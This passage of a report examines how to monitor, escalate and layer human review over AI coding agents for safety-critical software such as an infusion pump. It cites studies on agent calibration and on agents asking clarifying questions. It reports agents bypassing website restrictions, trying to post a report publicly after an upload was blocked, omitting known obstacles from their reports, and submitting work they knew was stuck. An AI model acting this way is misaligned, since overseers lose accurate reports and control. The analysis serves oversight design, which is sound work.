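When faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate looks small. Suppose the manufacturer's pumps deliver 100,000 infusions a month, and in 10 of them a pump stays silent when air enters the tube. A program scores every pump log by how unusual it looks, and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each alarm. The detection and false-alarm rates here are invented:

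| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| Medium | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | 27 hours |
| High | 30% | 0.01% | 3 | 10 | 23% | 3 hours |

At the low threshold, the engineer works through about 112 alarms for each real one. The engineer will learn that alarms are nearly always false and may dismiss the real ones too, just as people get used to permission prompts. The nominal 90% detection rate would then be a poor guide to how many real problems the engineer catches.

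The high threshold misses seven of the ten cases but might still be the better choice here. Every pump has the same software, so an engineer who understands one real alarm has found the fault in all of them. But an agent's destructive command may happen only once, and catching the next one doesn't bring the data back, so there is more reason to accept false alarms when monitoring agents. Based on the figures for Claude Code's auto mode classifier, if 5 actions out of 10,000 were dangerous, its quick first stage alone would catch four or five of them with about 850 false alarms, and both stages together would catch about four with 40.

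A much better signal for the pump would be any log in which the sensor detects air and no alarm sounds within two seconds. A program that checked for this would catch nearly every case and raise few false alarms, provided the pump recorded when its alarm actually sounded. But an engineer who thought of the rule before release could have turned it into a bench test and found the fault then. General measures of "unusual" behaviour are meant to catch the faults that nobody thought of, but they raise the most false alarms.

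### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and waits before extending it to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. A monitoring program compares the new version with the old one on measures such as crashes and failed requests. With automatic rollback, the program restores the old version if the new one does clearly worse. This removes the delay while a person wakes up, reads the alert and decides. Rollback still starts only when a chosen measure crosses a threshold, so a fault that doesn't affect those measures won't trigger it.

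The benefit of staged release is easy to see when a fault appears at once. If a new version crashes every device it reaches, a 1% stage limits the damage to one device in a hundred. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without such stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. A small first stage would probably have prevented most of this. Such incidents and arithmetic make a good case for staged release, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents overall.

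Rare faults are another matter. Suppose the pump's fault appears once in every 10,000 infusions, as in the example above, and each stage lasts a month:

| Stage | Infusions | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pumps | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10% of pumps | 10,000 | 63% |
| All pumps | 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

Nine times out of ten, the first month passes without a case, and the manufacturer extends the release. A longer first stage would help, but with 1% of the pumps it would have to last about two and a half years to give a 95% chance of at least one case. Even when a case occurs, someone or something has to notice it.

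### A defect that stayed hidden for three months

A Microsoft outage in November 2026 shows how a fault can pass through a staged release. For almost 24 hours from 12 November, many organisations around the world could not use their email. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes this to a latent Windows defect on gateway servers, which pass users' connections to its email service, Exchange Online. Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports from the company's statement that AI agents were not involved, but the monitoring problem is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

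Microsoft introduced the defect in July, in a fix for an earlier problem. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, the fix spread worldwide over several weeks with no observed issues and then ran for more than three months "without impact". Load tests had missed the defect because Microsoft ran them on older, weaker hardware. On newer machines with more processor cores, a heavy load could make many processes wait for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding.

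That load came when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. No monitor could have detected the problem in August, because the servers were behaving correctly then.

The timeline combines details from Information Age with those from the final report as summarised in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026):

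| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the shared gateways; in the following hours, isolated servers fail in some regions |
| 16:20 | The outage begins, and engineers receive a high-priority alert |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that missing servers, not extra traffic, are causing the overload |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other attempted repairs have not worked |
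| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers find that competing processes are blocking connections |
| 07:20 | A repair reverses the July change on some of the servers |
| 16:10 | The outage ends |

The alert came promptly, but engineers needed another eight hours to find the mechanism and 15 to begin reversing the change. The isolated failures before the outage might have let them start investigating sooner. But single servers fail routinely in a network this large, so an alarm that woke someone for a few such failures would nearly always be false.

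The system made the outage worse by automatically redirecting users from failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed under the extra load. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that the normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier. Engineers had to write an update to restore the old connection code. According to El Cronista, they then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the repair, restart it again and return it to use.

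An email outage can disrupt medical care, even though few people would classify email as safety-critical. During Microsoft's outage, hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services had problems, some operations were cancelled, and urgent cancer referrals were delayed or otherwise disrupted, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft's planned changes mostly aim to limit the spread of a failure. They include smaller failure zones and separate blocks of gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). This is sensible, because the next hidden defect will probably depend on a different combination of conditions.

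Woodruff sees the outage as a warning about AI-generated code. He argues that if code that people carefully wrote and reviewed can hide a defect for three months, companies that release far more code and read less of it should expect more such defects. He concedes that he can't show critics an outage that AI-written code demonstrably caused. In the Undo survey, 81% of the engineering leaders reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months, but "linked" is a loose term and the figure relies on their own judgement.

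### When the first failure does the damage

A failed request to an online service usually does little harm, but in safety-critical software the first failure may cause an accident. The airliner's faulty rudder limit works correctly until the two airspeed readings differ by more than 10 knots in the wrong direction. A monitor on the ground might learn of the problem from the flight data only after the rudder had turned too far.

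A long period without accidents cannot show that such software is safe enough either. Aviation engineers commonly work with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. As a rule of thumb, if no failure occurs in N hours, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/N per hour. Showing from experience that software meets the limit would therefore take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate.

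Monitoring can still find a fault through cases that do no harm. Suppose that one in ten of the pump's silent episodes injures a patient, and that in the others the bubble is small or a nurse notices it. If an engineer recognises the fault from the first episode, the chance that it has already injured someone is 10%. If the manufacturer checks the logs only once a month, and ten episodes have occurred by then, the chance is 65%. Faster monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but not below the 10% from the first episode.

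The manufacturer can protect that first patient only by finding the fault before release or building a safeguard into the pump. A separate circuit could stop the motor within a fraction of a second of detecting air, whether or not the alarm sounds or anyone is watching.

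## Escalation: deciding which cases reach a person

A monitor has to notice a problem. With escalation, the automation sends the problem to a person, who can do other work until a case arrives. This helps only if the right cases are escalated, because nobody looks at the rest. A team that escalates everything is back to checking every change by hand.

### Three kinds of trigger

A fixed rule escalates a case based on what it concerns. The infusion pump's manufacturer could send every change in the alarm or motor code to a safety engineer, however simple the change looks. The rule doesn't depend on an estimate of whether the code is correct, and the team can check in advance which files it covers. It misses changes in other files that still affect the alarm, such as a change to a shared clock function that the mute timer uses.

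Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes such rules for banks. If a task touches a function that the regulator considers strategic, such as credit approval, the agent stops and returns control to a person, who reviews the approach before the agent writes any code and authorises the deployment afterwards. Kang intends uncertain cases to be handled the same way. But the published procedure checks for customer-facing code first, so a doubtful change to a banking app would go to a middle tier, where a person approves only the deployment. A type of task can also move to a lighter tier if it meets certain conditions, including 20 deployments without a problem. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, 20 clean deployments are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

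A measured signal escalates a case when the work itself looks doubtful, such as when the agent states low confidence, a test fails, or two checkers disagree. Such signals can reveal problems in places that no rule lists, but their absence is weak evidence that the code is right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports on agents run five times on each task and describes a failure in which an agent returns the same wrong patch every time. Agreement between different models can be just as misleading. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models predict whether agents would solve 100 programming tasks. All three gave the same yes-or-no prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A team that escalated only the disagreements would probably have missed most of the failures. When prompted to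 look for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right about 38% of those.

The third trigger is the agent's own request for help. An agent may stop to ask when it finds a gap in the requirement or conflicting instructions. This can raise questions that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only if the agent notices the problem and stops.

### One case, from trigger to decision and back

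Suppose the agent notices that the pump's requirement doesn't cover a blockage that gets worse while the alarm is muted, and asks whether this counts as a new alarm. The tool pauses work on the alarm code and sends the case to a safety engineer. A useful request includes the unclear sentence, what the pump would do under each interpretation, and what the agent has already changed. An engineer who receives only "please confirm the alarm logic" has to find the problem again.

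The engineer consults the hazard analysis, asks clinical staff how quickly a worsening blockage becomes dangerous, and decides that the alarm must sound again if the pressure passes a second limit. This decision should go in the written requirement as well as the reply to the agent, because testers and later agents will work from the requirement. The engineer also adds a test for it. The alarm code has to wait until the engineer answers. If the tool let the agent continue after an hour without a reply, an unanswered question would count as approval.

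The case then goes back to the agent, which may misunderstand the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWE-Clar*, using nine AI models and 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each agent questioned a simulated client before it wrote any code. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, then answered questions about the requirements. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents got it wrong 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the model. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its code failed the tests. The safety engineer therefore shouldn't close the case just because the agent replies that it has understood. The new test has to pass, and the change still needs its ordinary review.

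The agent's answers to such questions could also help decide which cases to escalate. When an agent had explained a requirement wrongly, its code passed the matching tests only 34% to 68% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% after a correct explanation. The pump's team could ask the agent what happens if air enters the tube while a blockage alarm is muted, and escalate if the answer is wrong. A correct answer would prove less, since about one in ten correctly explained requirements still led to faulty code.

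### When a human look is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows which cases a team should escalate. Let p be the chance that the agent's output is right, L the loss if an error passes, c the cost of a human look, and m the chance that the person misses an error. If nobody looks, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If someone looks, the team pays c and still loses L whenever there is an error and the person misses it, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p)mL. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

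(1 − p)(1 − m)L > c

The left side is the loss that the human look can be expected to prevent. Solved for p, the condition is p < 1 − c / ((1 − m)L). Suppose a look costs 100 and an error that passes costs 100,000:

| Chance that the person misses an error | Escalate if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.998 |
| 86% | 0.993 |
| 95% | 0.980 |

The 86% is approximately the miss rate of Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The less a person catches, the fewer cases are worth sending to them. Sending fewer saves money on useless checks but doesn't make the product safer. At p = 0.993, seven in 1,000 outputs are wrong, and this person would catch about one of them. A team gains more by lowering the miss rate, m, for example by giving the person more time or a more specific question. It also has to limit the number of cases, because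 reviewing many sound ones makes people less attentive.

The formula holds only if the person never rejects sound work. If they wrongly reject a share f of it, at a cost of R each time, the right side becomes c + pfR. With f at 2% and R at 1,000, the threshold for the person who misses 86% falls from 0.993 to about 0.991. It would fall further if a wrong rejection held up an urgent safety fix.

For the pump's alarm, L is far higher than 100,000. If an error that passes costs 10 million, even the reviewer who misses 86% of errors should check any change whose chance of being right is below 0.99993. No team can tell whether an agent's work is that reliable, so the calculation supports the fixed rule that every alarm change goes to a person.

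### Chow's rule and learning to defer

With m = 0, this formula is much older than coding agents. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* deals with when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to decide. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character if the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. In the example above, t is 100 divided by 100,000, which gives the same threshold of 0.999.

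Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same penalty, regardless of how well a person would handle it. "Learning to defer", a term that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, takes the person's ability into account. The system learns from past cases that record both the right answer and the person's decision, so it can defer the cases where the person is likely to do better. Mozannar and Sontag developed the training method further in 2020.

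Suppose two of the pump's changes each have a 99% chance of being right. One changes the units on the display, where the reviewer misses 20% of errors, and the other changes how two timers interact, where the same reviewer misses 95%. With the costs used above, human review costs 100 per change and prevents an expected loss of 800 in the display change but only 50 in the timer change. Chow's rule treats the two changes alike, but a system that had learned to defer would send only the display change to this reviewer. The timer change needs a different check, such as a bench test.

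A manufacturer would find such a system hard to train because it needs many cases in which the team knows both whether the code was right and what the reviewer decided. In practice, getting those cases means planting faults. The estimates of p also become outdated when the team changes its AI model.

### What poor calibration does

All these thresholds depend on p, and the simplest way to get p is to ask the agent how confident it is. That works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it states 0.999 confidence in each of 1,000 changes, so the team escalates none of them. If that figure is correct, about 1 change is wrong. If the true accuracy is 0.98, 20 are wrong, and the team loses 2 million instead of the expected 100,000. Even the person who misses 86% of errors would catch an average of 2.8 of the 20, saving 280,000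 for 100,000 in checking costs.

Confidence scores help in choosing which cases to escalate only if the agent has discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration alone isn't enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that states 70% confidence for everything. If 70% of its work is right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help because every case gets the same one.

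Conversely, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that in software tasks a score can separate easy cases from risky ones and still be far off as a probability. No single measure of uncertainty was reliable across all the tasks and models in the study. With a score that only ranks well, a team can escalate the lowest-scoring tenth of its changes, but it can't use the formula to work out whether a tenth is enough.

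A claim of 0.999 is also expensive to check. By the rule of thumb for rare failures, a team would have to examine 3,000 changes with that stated confidence and find no errors to be 95% sure the claim is true. At 100 per change, this would cost 300,000 for each new version of the model.

### How well coding agents judge their own work

Kaddour and colleagues compared coding agents' predictions with their results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real programs. After an agent had finished, another agent built on the same model inspected the patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The researchers also asked for estimates before the work began, and tried a version of the inspection in which the agent had to look for bugs first:

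| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate from the patch | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Looking for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth, but they were still at least 20 points too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart. Ordinary inspections were also poor at this, and would have rated a working patch above a failing one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

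Falling confidence during the work was no better as a warning. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it dropped about as far on tasks the agent went on to solve. A rule to escalate when confidence falls would therefore have interrupted both good and bad runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents were instead overconfident in long web-browsing tasks. Their confidence still averaged 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

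Coding agents can overrate or underrate their own work. In preliminary tests for Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then scored their own results from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves an average of 20 points above their results on hidden tests. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident, and several times gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, often by more than 10 points. Underrating is safer, but it would send a person more work that is already sound. On one large program, both newer models guessed around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

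The share of errors that a confidence threshold catches can depend on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested this on research questions, not code. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 123 questions with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence never fell below 90%, so a rule to escalate answers below that level would have caught none of its 21 wrong answers. With Claude Fable 5, the same rule would have escalated 26 answers, including 8 of the 13 wrong ones.

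### Whether agents ask when a task is unclear

An agent that asks a good question can prevent an error that no confidence score would reveal. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that agents given programming tasks with details removed performed up to 74% better when they questioned the user than when they didn't.

Agents often don't ask, however. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks, half of them in software engineering and half in database queries. Each had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two requirements that conflict. Most gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question addressed one of the gaps. These are the results for software engineering, with three attempts per task:

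| Model | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

This trigger's detection rate is the share of gaps the agent asks about, which is below 40% for every model. The sharp drop in solved tasks exaggerates how often agents miss gaps, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with a one-in-three chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four only about 1% of the time.

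Trinh and colleagues also found that noticing a problem and escalating it are separate skills. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, the model had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Training can improve this. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed a gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software engineering.

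Newer models ask useful questions when someone tells them to. In the Upwork tasks, Li and colleagues instructed the agents to clarify important details before they started coding. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, then completed 67% of the tasks. For two other models, the researchers also measured what the questions were worth:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
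|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions made up for a little over half of the loss caused by the missing information. The agents had been told to ask, so these results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The results do suggest that the pump's team should give such an instruction, for example to list, before editing the code, every situation that the alarm requirement leaves open.

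This would help with the worsening blockage, which the requirement doesn't mention. It would help less with the single mute timer fault, because the agent misread a clear requirement and so had no indication that anything was missing.

### Claude Code's fallback and Hedwig

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. A single block can also lead to a question for the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

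An agent should seldom reach the limits by chance. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's early tests, it would need to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to be blocked twenty times. An agent that reaches the limit is therefore more likely to be in real conflict with the rules or doing work that the classifier regularly misjudges. But the count leaves out dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. The fallback also brings back the same permission prompts at which most testers approved a dangerous command. A person would be more likely to decide correctly with a list of the blocked actions and an explanation of what the agent was trying to do.

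In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) combine all three kinds of trigger in an experimental coding agent. They first surveyed 21 developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents at least weekly. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig enforces fixed rules, such as a ban on editing certain files, outside the AI model, so the model can't reinterpret them. It gives other actions a score between 0 and 1, based on features such as the size of the change, the developer's past approvals and refusals, and the model's stated confidence. In the demonstration, actions above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig listed them for the developer to inspect later. For actions below 0.20, it stopped and asked the developer.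 The model could also request help, and a summary counted these requests separately from those triggered by the rules and scores. A team could use the counts to see whether its rules are too strict or its model hardly ever requests help.

In a small test with 11 edits, another AI model judged that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig made four and Claude Code none. The researchers ran each condition once, with simulated developers, and have not yet tested Hedwig with real users.

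The more serious problem for safety-critical work is that Hedwig's score is based on what a developer tends to approve, not on whether the code is right. Hedwig relaxes some of its checks for developers who approve at least 90% of actions, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading would therefore teach the system to ask less often. The score also doesn't yet reflect whether a change is reversible, although the loss L depends heavily on that. Later inspection is adequate for an edit to a local file but too late for a command that has already changed a connected pump.

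### Agents that don't report an obstacle

Escalation also fails when an agent meets an obstacle and doesn't report it to a person. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal tests and other internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Claude could have stopped at each of these restrictions and asked a person.

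Training may partly explain why models don't escalate. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. Training that rewards finishing a task but not asking a good question gives a model little incentive to escalate.

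In November, OpenAI described a related problem in its safety report on two new models, which were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than an earlier model (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such omissions also affect reviewers and approvers, who may read the agent's report first and sometimes read nothing else.

A team can rely less on the agent's honesty by having other software record the obstacles the agent meets. Suppose the agent can't connect to the pump's test bench, runs its tests on a simulation instead, and reports that they all passed. The server that controls the bench logs the failed connection. If a fixed rule escalates any alarm change that lacks a bench result, the case reaches the safety engineer even if the agent never mentions the problem.

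## Combining the roles in a safety-critical project

A manufacturer that uses coding agents for safety-critical software has to combine the four roles so that each check catches faults the others miss. Few companies have published how they do this. The closest studies are small or cover ordinary software, and none of those on coding agents measured how many faults each check caught.

### A separate verify tool at AUMOVIO

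*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant built jointly by staff of Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier. AUMOVIO has tried it on C and C++ code for cars. The assistant's "generate" tool writes a function from its specification, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against rules based on car-industry coding standards. One rule requires the program to confirm that a pointer is valid before using it.

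Most coding agents decide when to run a check. At AUMOVIO, developers could also run the verify tool on any code they chose. The researchers think a model is badly placed to judge whether code it wrote needs scrutiny, which is similar to the reasoning behind the standards' independence rules.

Nine developers volunteered to use the assistant on their own production work for two weeks. Four used it daily and four rarely. When asked which tool they used most, they chose verify four times and the other two tools three times each. They also ran verify on code written by people.

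In a separate test on 574 C functions, the best AI model broke an average of 1.22 coding rules per function, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' own production code. In the pilot, however, only one developer said the assistant's code always followed the rules. Five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

Their caution was reasonable. The automatic checker only matches patterns in the text, so it counts a missing pointer check as a violation even when another part of the program guarantees the pointer is valid. The AI models added such checks everywhere, which improved their scores without necessarily making the code safer. In a car's small computers, the extra checks also take up memory and complicate timing calculations.

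Zinovyeva and colleagues didn't test whether the generated functions worked. They have no record of whether the developers put any of the code into use or how much they edited it first. All the pilot results are the developers' own accounts. Rules like these would probably not catch the fault in the airliner's rudder limit, because code that handles every pointer correctly can still mishandle a negative number.

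### Human control without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a more extreme arrangement, in which a woman without formal software training used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform's functions included scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking. She couldn't review the code, so a separate AI agent did. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

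She controlled the work mainly through approvals. She approved the agent's approach before it wrote any code, tried the result in a private test version, and decided whether it went into use. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. The agents had no access to the live data, so protecting it didn't depend on her noticing a mistake.

Trying the software worked well for things she could see, such as a page or a booking. It didn't work for backups, where the automatic checks misled her. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if two of ten checks had failed to run and the other eight had passed, it would have shown 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly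 classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with public lists of security concerns and found that she had a relevant check for 69 of the 84 items. The comparison does not show how well those checks worked.

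This is one person's experience with business software, and she helped create the process under study. Ferris and Bonilla didn't measure whether the process reduced defects or whether the platform was secure. But the backup failures are relevant to the infusion pump, because trying the pump for a few minutes won't show an approver whether its event log is complete.

### The V-model and agents' pull requests

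The V-model is a way of pairing each stage of design with a test at the same level of detail. The left arm of the V runs down from the requirements to the design of individual pieces of code. The right arm runs up from tests of those pieces to tests of the finished product. For the pump, the pairs might look like this:

| Design work | Matching check | Question for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Acceptance test | Can a nurse mute one alarm and still hear a different one? |
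| System design | System test | Does the assembled pump sound when air enters the tube during a mute? |
| Architecture | Integration test | Does the air sensor's signal reach the alarm code? |
| Module design | Unit test | Does the mute function keep a separate time for each alarm? |

Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, looked for these pairs in 1,454 pull requests from agents and the same number from people, all from 741 public software projects. An AI model judged the first three pairs, and a fixed rule decided the fourth from the changed files and the names of existing tests. The researchers expected agents to omit the matching check more often than people. Their tool found the opposite:

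| Pair | Agents' changes without evidence of a matching check | People's changes without such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and acceptance test | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Architecture and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Module design and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% |

The percentages leave out changes to which a pair didn't apply. The difference for architecture wasn't statistically significant.

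The tool also failed its accuracy test. Two people labelled 25 of the pull requests, and Dautovi and Wu had decided in advance that the tool should agree with the final labels at least 80% of the time. Agreement ranged from 4% to 60%, depending on the pair. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so their labels were a poor standard for judging the tool.

Agents may have scored better partly because they document their work more thoroughly. Of their pull requests, 29.7% linked to a description of the problem, compared with 11.6% of people's. When the researchers adjusted for this, the presence of tests and the size of the change, the agents' lead in matched work shrank by 34% to 60% on the three pairs that the AI model judged. On the fourth pair, no clear difference remained.

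Dautovi and Wu did not measure defects, reviewers' effort, or what happened after the merge. The pump's single mute timer shows why a matching test is weak evidence by itself. The agent supplied a new function and two tests for it, so the pair would count as complete under the fixed rule. A safety project needs a stricter link between each sentence of the requirement and a test that fails when the software violates that sentence.

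### Graduated oversight by risk

Most teams don't have time to check everything this thoroughly. Graduated oversight gives risky changes more human attention and routine changes less. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, half of the 203 developers said they required additional human review for high-risk changes.

The rules that Kang proposed for banks in June 2026 apply this idea. They sort tasks into tiers by regulatory importance, closeness to customers, data sensitivity and whether the bank can reverse the change. A person approves deployment in the two upper tiers, while in the lowest the software is deployed automatically and the bank monitors it.

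Kang estimates that the proposed tiered controls would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of agents working without them. The central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks are in the lowest tier and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are in the middle tier and keep 85%, and 10% are in the strictest tier and keep 55%. The average is 91%. Nobody has tested the proposal in use, and the estimate doesn't cover how many faults the tiers would catch.

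Meta has used a similar system on a large scale, though for ordinary software (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). The system gives each change a risk score and has an AI model read the code. Changes that pass every check can merge without human review, and the rest go to a person. The system reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at one third the rate.

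Those ratios don't show that automatic review is safer than human review, because the system selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example of how the risk score might perform, in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 changes out of 100,000 would cause an incident. The riskiest 10,000 would then contain 60 of them, a rate of 0.6%, and the other 90,000 would contain 40, a rate of about 0.04%. The rate among the riskiest changes would be more than 13 times the rate among the others before any review.

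Meta's system excludes some automated tasks with "test" in their name, so that changes to tests don't go through without human oversight. This precaution would also suit a pump manufacturer. If the manufacturer sends every change in the alarm and motor code to a person, it could do the same for changes to the tests that cover this code.

### How layers of checks add up

Suppose agents produce 100 faulty changes. Tests catch 80% of them, a reviewer catches half of the rest, and an approver catches 10% of what remains. All these rates are illustrative. The second calculation keeps the same tests and approver but assumes that faults which escape the tests are also hard for the reviewer, who catches only 20% of them:

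| After this check | Faulty changes left, reviewer catches 50% | Faulty changes left, reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer | 10 | 16 |
| Approver | 9 | 14.4 |

About 14 faulty changes pass in the second case, compared with 9 in the first. The reviewer could still have a detection rate of 50% across all 100 faulty changes, because most of them are easy to spot. A rate measured on ordinary faults can therefore greatly overstate how well the reviewer detects the faults that get past the tests.

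Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the mathematics. Let a be the chance that the first check misses a particular fault, and b the chance that the second one does. If two people check separately, the chance that both miss that fault is ab. Averaged over all faults, this gives

share missed by both = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

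The covariance measures whether the same faults tend to be hard for both checks. It is positive if they are, and negative if each check is strong where the other is weak. When the second check repeats the first, the covariance can't be negative, so the chance that both miss a fault can't be lower than the product of their miss rates.

For example, suppose a reviewer misses 10% of easy faults and 90% of hard ones, and half the faults are of each kind. One review misses 50% overall. Two such reviews would miss 1% of the easy faults and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, not the 25% that multiplying 50% by 50% would give.

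Littlewood and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment on railway signalling. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two simulated signalling programs, using faults that signalling companies had found in real work. The results cover 27 students who looked for the faults by reading code and 36 who looked for them by testing:

| Checks | Faults missed | Prediction from simple multiplication |
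|---|---|---|
| One code reading | 42.6% | – |
| One round of testing | 48.3% | – |
| Two code readings | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Combining one code reading with one round of testing worked better than two code readings or two rounds of testing, even though testing alone was the weaker method. The two methods found different faults. For example, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers. The figures for combined checks were calculated from individual results, and the participants were students, so the exact rates may not apply to engineers.

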